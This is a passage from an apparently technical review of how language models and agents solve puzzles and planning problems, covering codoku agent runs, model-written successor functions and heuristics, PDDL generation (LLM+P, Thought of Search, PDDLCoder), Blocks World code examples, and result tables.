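The number of tool calls had little to do with success. In its successful runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made a median of 49 calls on small puzzles and 78.5 on large ones, more than any other model at every size, but it solved the fewest small puzzles. Claude Opus 5, which had the best overall score, averaged 23 to 34 requests per run, compared with 62 to 85 for DeepSeek.

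On larger puzzles, agents used most of their extra calls to search for possible fillings, and these searches rarely produced a candidate to test. Of the 876 unsuccessful runs, 815 ended without a candidate solution, and 694 ran out of time. Only 17% of the unsuccessful runs executed a candidate, while every successful run did so at least once, with a median of five. An unfinished codoku does not run, so the agent can't get feedback from the interpreter on which blank is wrong until it has filled them all.

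Doubling the time, cost and request limits let GPT-5.6 Sol solve eight more large puzzles, and a higher reasoning effort added 11. The paper reports both figures out of 54, but Sol had failed on only 46 large puzzles in the main test, so the exact rates are uncertain. Forty of the attempts with doubled limits still ran out of time.

The agents that succeeded used reasoning to make the search smaller. Claude Opus 5 solved one small puzzle in 36 minutes that the other four models did not solve within the hour. The program in this puzzle had to produce several checksums, which are numbers computed from many intermediate values at once. Claude read the checking program and simplified the equations by hand, then tried 96 million random fillings without success. It noticed that its search kept producing the same few values, so it changed the set of operators and found a match in the next search.

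That solution combines algebra, a large search and a correction to the search, none of which would have been enough alone. The puzzle is so hard because a wrong checksum gives little indication of which blank to change, whereas a wrong digit in Sudoku soon clashes with another in its row.

### Where search and feedback help

None of these test sets compares a program, a rule checker and a full agent loop on the same puzzles, so they cannot show exactly how much each contributes. GPT-4o's improvement on SymBench is the best evidence here for the value of running a calculation or search. It fits the controlled experiments of Tong and colleagues, which attributed the gain in accuracy to running a program. But GPT-4o could also read the output and revise its code. In PuzzlePlex, where models could not do this, many programs failed on errors that one test run would have revealed. Some of the apparent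 benefit of running a search therefore comes from repairing the program that performs it.

Feedback on moves helps most where a mistake breaks a rule. PuzzlePlex includes SudoKill, a two-player Sudoku in which the first player to make an illegal entry loses. At the harder level, giving GPT-4.1 a list of legal moves raised its score from 0.10 to 0.70. By contrast, Schepanowski and Ling found that no model solved a single 8-puzzle instance when given the same kind of list. In the 8-puzzle, as in Tower of Hanoi, a series of legal moves can keep returning to earlier positions. A rule checker therefore suits grid-filling puzzles better than puzzles about reaching a goal, for which the model needs a search or a method.

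Many of the failures involve unfamiliar rules and spatial layouts, but mostly in tests without an interpreter. Schepanowski and Ling left code out of their experiment because a search program could have solved the 8-puzzle without the model doing any planning. A SAT solver found solutions to all the pencil puzzles. Unfamiliar rules can still lead a model to write the wrong program, but the PuzzlePlex scores don't separate such mistakes from syntax errors and badly formed output.

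Codoku is the only puzzle set here on which strong models kept failing with every tool available, mainly because it requires a vast search with no obvious shortcut. The hardness results for problems such as Sokoban give reason to expect such cases. A puzzle's difficulty depends on how many possible fillings the solver can rule out without trying them, not just on how many there are. The large codokus have about $10^{468}$ times as many fillings as the small ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell only from 67% to 54%.

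Li and colleagues also ran a pilot test on CruxEval, an older set of questions about what short Python functions do. GLM 5.2, working as a coding agent, answered all 1,600 correctly, each within five minutes. Each question included a complete program that the agent could run. GLM 5.3 solved only half of the small codokus, where it had to work out most of the program before it could run anything.

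## Programs as planners and formal models for solvers

In the tests that allowed code, the model usually decided what its program should do. Planning researchers instead decide in advance which part of the work the model does. The model may write a complete program that plans for a whole family of problems, write one component of an existing search algorithm, or describe the problem in PDDL and leave the planning to a solver.

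### One small task, three divisions of labour

The four-block task from the Apple test shows how these differ. The goal is to rearrange the stacks A-B and C-D, listed from bottom to top, into the single stack D-B-C-A. For now, though, the table has room for every block, as in the classical puzzle.

A complete program can put all the blocks on the table and then build the goal stack from the bottom up:

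```python
def plan(stacks, goal):
    moves = []
    for i in range(len(stacks)):
        while len(stacks[i]) > 1:
            block = stacks[i].pop()
            stacks.append([block])      # a new place on the table
            moves.append([block, i, len(stacks) - 1])
    place = {s[0]: i for i, s in enumerate(stacks)}
    for block in goal[1:]:
        moves.append([block, place[block], place[goal[0]]])
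    return moves

print(plan([["A", "B"], ["C", "D"]], ["D", "B", "C", "A"]))
```

It prints five moves, each with a block, its old place and its new one:

```
[B,0,2] [D,1,3] [B,2,3] [C,1,3] [A,0,3]
```

B and D come down to new places, and then B, C and A go onto D. The same code works for any number of blocks if the goal is a single stack of all of them. Planning researchers call such a program a generalized plan. It does no searching, so it handles hundreds of blocks in a fraction of a second, but the model can write one only if it knows or finds a method that always works.

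To use a search instead, the model writes two functions. The successor function takes a position and returns every position one legal move away, and the goal test checks whether a position contains the finished stack. At the start, B can go onto D or the table, and D can go onto B or the table, so the successor function returns four positions. Breadth-first search then finds a four-move plan: D to the table, B onto D, C onto B, A onto C. Four blocks have only 73 arrangements on an open table, but ten have about 59 million, so larger puzzles need a guided search.

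A heuristic provides it by estimating how far each position is from the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, describe one that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Blocks World. Each misplaced block adds 1 to the score, plus 2 for every block on top of it. If "misplaced" means that the wrong thing is directly underneath, the starting position scores 8. A and C contribute 3 each, because each has a block on top, and B and D contribute 1 each. The four possible first moves lead to these scores:

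| First move | Score |
|---|---|
| D to the table | 5 |
| B to the table | 6 |
| B onto D | 9 |
| D onto B | 10 |

Greedy best-first search always continues from the lowest-scoring position it has found. Here it moves D to the table, and the score then falls to 2, 1 and 0 along the four-move plan. A bad heuristic can send the search on long detours, but it can't make the plan illegal, because every move comes from the successor function.

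A model that writes PDDL supplies no method. It writes the start and the goal as lists of facts, such as `(on B A)`, and defines actions like this one, which puts a block on the table:

```
(:action to-table
  :parameters (?b ?x)
  :precondition (and (on ?b ?x) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (on-table ?b) (clear ?x) (not (on ?b ?x))))
```

A solver derives the successors and the goal test from this action and a similar one for putting one block on another. It also uses its own general-purpose heuristic.

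### From LLM+P to Thought of Search

In LLM+P (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote only part of the PDDL. It translated a description in ordinary language into a problem file, which lists the objects, the start and the goal. A person had to supply the domain file, which defines the actions, as *SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out. In the four-block task, the model would have described the stacks, but a person would already have decided how much room the table has.

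Silver and colleagues had a model write complete planning programs in Python, ran each program on a few problems, and told the model which problems the program had failed. This work inspired *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), which applied a similar approach to problems that need a search. Methods such as Tree of Thoughts asked a language model for the next positions at every step, which took many calls and could let illegal moves into the search. Katz and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write a successor function and a goal test. A person who understood the problem checked the code and reported any mistakes to GPT-4. An ordinary search program then used the code without calling the model again.

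One of their problems was the 24 Game, in which the player is dealt a hand of four numbers and combines them by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 needed an average of 1.2 exchanges to write the successor function and one to write the goal test. In five repetitions, the resulting programs worked through all 1,362 hands in two to seven seconds, about as long as GPT-4 took for a single reply. Tree of Thoughts used about 100 calls per hand and solved 75% of a sample of 100 hands.

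Katz and colleagues report perfect accuracy, with solutions for 1,361 hands and a correct "no solution" for the other one. The "no solution" verdict is doubtful because exactly 1,362 of the 1,820 possible hands of four numbers from 1 to 13 can make 24, so the collection probably contains only solvable hands. The goal test printed in the paper requires the result to equal 24 exactly. The hand 3, 3, 8, 8 has the solution 8 / (3 − 8/3), but Python rounds 8/3 and gets 23.99999999999999. The printed code would therefore find no solution for this hand, which may well be the one reported as unsolvable. Katz and colleagues warn that code can pass its tests and still be wrong in a corner case.

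*Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2026) replaced the person in this loop with unit tests, which are small checks with known answers. A successor function is *sound* if every position it returns is one legal move away, and *complete* if it returns all such positions. An unsound function can lead to an illegal plan, and an incomplete one can miss a solution. The tests include examples for the goal test, a quick check of each move during a trial search, and a few positions with known successors.

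On each of five problem types, including Blocks World and Sokoban, most of the models tested wrote code that solved every test problem in at least one of five attempts. They were limited to ten calls per function and ten minutes per search. Counting a success in any of five attempts is generous, since a user with a new problem may not know which attempt worked.

### Heuristics written by models

Successor functions leave the search unguided, so Corrêa and colleagues had models write heuristics to guide it. They gave each model the PDDL domain, its smallest and largest training problems, example heuristics for two other domains, some of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model wrote 25 heuristics per domain. The researchers ran them on 99 training problems, kept the one that solved the most, and tested it on 90 new problems, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for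 each. The new problems were generally much larger, with up to 488 blocks in Blocks World, compared with 29 in training.

Pyperplan, a slow teaching planner written in Python, solved 373 of the 720 test problems with heuristics generated by DeepSeek-R1. It solved 243 with FF, a standard heuristic that estimates the distance to the goal by ignoring the facts that actions make false, and 120 with no guidance. Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++, solved at most 324 with any of the six general heuristics tested. Generating all the heuristics in the study cost about $7.

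Thinking models did better overall than their non-thinking counterparts. DeepSeek-V3's heuristics solved 283 problems. Those from a small model trained on R1's outputs solved 214, fewer than FF, and almost two-thirds of them crashed on every training problem. Writing 25 heuristics and testing them all makes up for much of the bad code.

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman, 2025) extends the approach to problems that are hard to express in PDDL. The rules are written in Rust, and the model writes a heuristic to go with them. The results often match those of the best planners for problems with numbers. Corrêa and colleagues note that in an earlier version, a person had to translate each domain into Rust and every new problem needed new calls to the model.

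A count of solved problems shows which of 25 heuristics is best but not what is wrong with the others. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026), the same researchers gave the model more useful feedback. They asked for heuristics good enough for hill climbing, which always moves to a successor with a lower score and never backs up. It gets stuck if it reaches a position *s* where no successor *s′* satisfies

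$$h(s') < h(s),$$

where *h* is the heuristic's score. A *direct* heuristic rules this out. Every position that hill climbing could reach, short of the goal, must have a lower-scoring successor, and none of those successors may be a dead end. Since the score falls with every move, hill climbing can't return to an earlier position, and it must eventually reach the goal.

In each training problem, a checking program moves repeatedly to a successor position with a lower score. At the first position where no successor scores lower, it stops and sends the model the position, its score and its successors' scores as a counterexample. This happened with the deadlock that Gupta and Nau described, in which block *a* is on *c*, *b* is on *d*, and the goal is to swap *a* and *b*. The model's first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, one to lift it and one to put it down, giving a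 score of 4. Once the arm lifted *b*, the heuristic added 2 because *a* was in the way, so the score rose to 2 × 2 − 1 + 2 = 5. Lifting *a* had the same effect, so hill climbing could not start. The repaired heuristic accounts from the outset for each block being in the other's way. It scores the starting position 6, and lifting either block lowers this to 5.

Pereira and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro on ten domains, again with 90 large test problems in each but only five minutes per problem:

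| Heuristic | Search | Solved, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| FF | Greedy best-first | 298 |
| Best of 25 from Gemini | Greedy best-first | 573 |
| Best of 25 from Gemini | Hill climbing | 430 |
| Repaired without counterexamples | Hill climbing | 412 |
| Repaired with counterexamples | Hill climbing | 623 |

Even without counterexamples, the model was told which problem its heuristic had failed on and how many positions the search had explored, so the difference between 412 and 623 is good evidence that the counterexamples themselves helped. They also saved work, because the model wrote an average of 3.4 heuristics per domain instead of 25, and checking them took about 11 minutes per domain, compared with 206 hours of processor time for the earlier method.

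### PDDL written by models

All of these heuristics depended on a correct set of rules that somebody else had written. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes the rules too. The researchers collected 711 problems in 23 domains and tested the agent on 106 problems from four held-out domains. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent produced usable plans for 95 of the 106, or 89.6%.

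The agent received a plain-language description of the domain and the problem, the names of the objects and actions, and the minimum details needed to carry out each action. It had to work out the facts that describe a position and each action's conditions and effects. It could check its syntax, run Fast Downward for up to a minute with 4 GB of memory, and show the resulting plan to a critic, a language model that read the original description but not the PDDL. It could revise its files for up to 50 rounds. The final test ran in a simulation with the true rules, which the agent never saw.

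These are the numbers of problems solved, with one attempt at each:

| Method | Elevator (20) | Hanoi (20) | Ring and Peg (30) | Satellite (36) | All (106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 18 | 15 | 28 | 34 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the critic | 18 | 17 | 12 | 26 | 73 |
| NL2Plan, an earlier PDDL method | 14 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 48 |
| Same model, planning in prose | 18 | 12 | 29 | 20 | 79 |

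Without the critic, the agent solved no more problems than the same model did by planning in prose, even though it had a syntax checker and a solver. A solver doesn't help if the problem is described to it incorrectly. But planning in prose never solved a problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test.

Of PDDLCoder's 11 failures, two ended without a plan. In the other nine, the solver found a plan that did not work in the simulation. One or two of these may be due to translation errors rather than the PDDL, since another language model converted each plan into the simulation's format and spoiled about 2% of correct plans in a separate test.

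The five failures on Tower of Hanoi are surprising because a six-line function can solve the puzzle. In this version, the description requires a disk's destination to be a peg. Laule and colleagues found that models often wrote PDDL that broke this requirement and could not fix it in time, perhaps because the textbook version allows a disk to move "onto" another disk.

The result also depends heavily on the model. In the same set-up, Gemma 4 31B solved 65 problems and gpt-oss-120b solved 56, but GLM 4.7 Flash solved one and Llama 4 Scout solved none. The last two could rarely write valid PDDL and kept repeating the same faulty edits.

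### A table with only three places

The four-block program shows how a plan can be correct for the wrong problem. The Apple version of Blocks World has only three places, numbered 0, 1 and 2, but the program moves B to place 2 and then D to place 3. Python reports no error because a fourth stack is one more item in a list. The program's five moves build D-B-C-A as intended, but the grader rejects the plan at the second move because place 3 doesn't exist.

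The PDDL action above contains the same specification error, because it lets any clear block go to the table even when there is no room. This is easy to repair in PDDL or a successor function. The model adds a condition that the destination must be an empty place, and the search then finds a legal plan, which takes seven moves if the finished stack must stand in place 0. The complete program is harder to repair because its method depends on spreading out the blocks.

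Whether a check catches the error depends on which rules the check uses:

| Mistake | Python interpreter | Validator with an open table | Validator with three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled function name | Stops with an error | Receives no plan | Receives no plan |
| Goal stack in the wrong order | Runs normally | Rejects the plan | Rejects the plan |
| Fourth place on the table | Runs normally | Accepts the plan | Rejects the second move |

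An interpreter catches code that cannot run, and a validator catches plans that break the rules it was given or miss the goal. A search for counterexamples can go further, because it looks for inputs on which a program fails. The faulty program treats table space as unlimited, although the table has only three places. No test with three blocks can expose this mistake, because the program never needs a fourth place. A checker that tries four blocks will find it if the checker's rules include the three-place limit. If those rules also allow unlimited space, the checker will find no counterexample at any size.

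Adding more checks of this kind doesn't catch a misread rule. If the model reads the rules as *R′* when they are really *R*, a validator built from *R′* shows only that the plan is valid under *R′*. The same applies to unit tests that the model writes. Cao and colleagues observe that when a problem is stated in ordinary language, the true problem often exists only in an expert's mind. Their tests are useful because they bring in some of that knowledge from outside the model's code.

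Laule and colleagues publish a real example. In Ring and Peg, a robot arm must move coloured rings to pegs of the same colour. The agent's first PDDL file had valid syntax, and the solver found an 11-step plan. In that plan, the arm puts the yellow ring on the yellow peg, on top of the green ring, and then takes the green ring out from underneath. The PDDL file doesn't forbid this, so a validator using the same file would accept the plan. The critic flagged the problem after comparing the plan with the original description.

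The agent then allowed only one ring per peg. This is stricter than the real rule, but the problem has four rings and five pegs, so the new 15-step plan works. If every peg held a ring and some rings were in the wrong place, the same file would make a solvable problem look impossible, because each ring could only go back to its own peg.

A critic is only a partial safeguard, because it is also a language model and may misread the description in the same way. Gemma 4 31B often failed to point out problems with its own plans, and 29% of its test problems ended with an unusable plan, compared with 8.5% for DeepSeek.

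Huang and colleagues found the same gap in PDDL that models wrote for 30 kinds of drone task. With their best method, a solver found plans for 95.19% of 270 problems. They stress that this shows only that the generated rules allow some solution, not that a drone could carry it out. So they ran each plan under the correct rules, and ran correct plans under the generated rules. The second test succeeded more often, which suggests that the models left out real restrictions more often than they invented false ones, as happened with the table and the rings.

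### Where the search still runs out

Correct rules do not guarantee a plan in a reasonable time. These are the problems solved in the eight domains that both studies of generated heuristics used, with averages over three runs in the last column:

| Domain (90 problems each) | FF, 30 minutes | DeepSeek-R1's heuristics, 30 minutes | Gemini's direct heuristics, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 66 | 77.3 |
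| Childsnack | 17 | 22 | 71.7 |
| Floortile | 10 | 4 | 40.7 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90.0 |
| Rovers | 28 | 32 | 42.7 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 | 30.0 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 | 75.0 |
| Transport | 29 | 59 | 68.0 |

In Spanner, a man walks down a one-way corridor and must collect enough spanners to tighten the nuts at the end. The problem is easy once you see that he can't go back, and a short program could solve every case. Yet the six general heuristics in Fast Downward each solved 30 of the 90 problems. The difficulty comes from using a general method where a simple, specific one exists, and a model can avoid this by writing code for the domain.

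Even the planner Scorpion Maidu failed on 16 of the 45 Blocksworld problems in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison with unaided models, although the unstack-and-rebuild method would solve them all. When a method like this is known, a complete program is a better choice than a PDDL file, provided the model has the rules right.

Improving the heuristics has helped little in Sokoban. Unguided search solved 24 of the 90 problems, and neither a newer model nor counterexamples raised the total above the 31 that FF solved. The largest test problem has 79 boxes in a 99 × 99 maze, whereas the largest training problem had four boxes. The slow Python planner partly explains the low totals, since a general heuristic in Fast Downward solved 43. That is still fewer than half, and no known simple method would let a complete program avoid the search.

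The other domain where the models struggled to write a good heuristic is Floortile, in which robots paint a grid and cannot step on wet tiles. Gemini needed about eight attempts there and nine in Sokoban, compared with two or fewer in several easier domains. Two of the three classical planners in the comparison with unaided models solved only ten of 45 Floortile problems.

Almost all the failures of the direct heuristics were timeouts. In 2,700 test runs, hill climbing got stuck only once, in Floortile, but about 830 runs reached the five-minute limit. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the heuristics are effectively direct on the large problems too. The timed-out runs are weaker evidence for this, because some might have got stuck later.

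They also describe hill climbing as solving problems without search. The planner itself does not search, but the heuristic is unrestricted Python code and may do extensive computation, even a search of its own, to score a single position. For any one problem, finding a direct heuristic is as hard as finding a plan. In a domain like Sokoban, a heuristic that always guides the planner correctly may take too long to compute.
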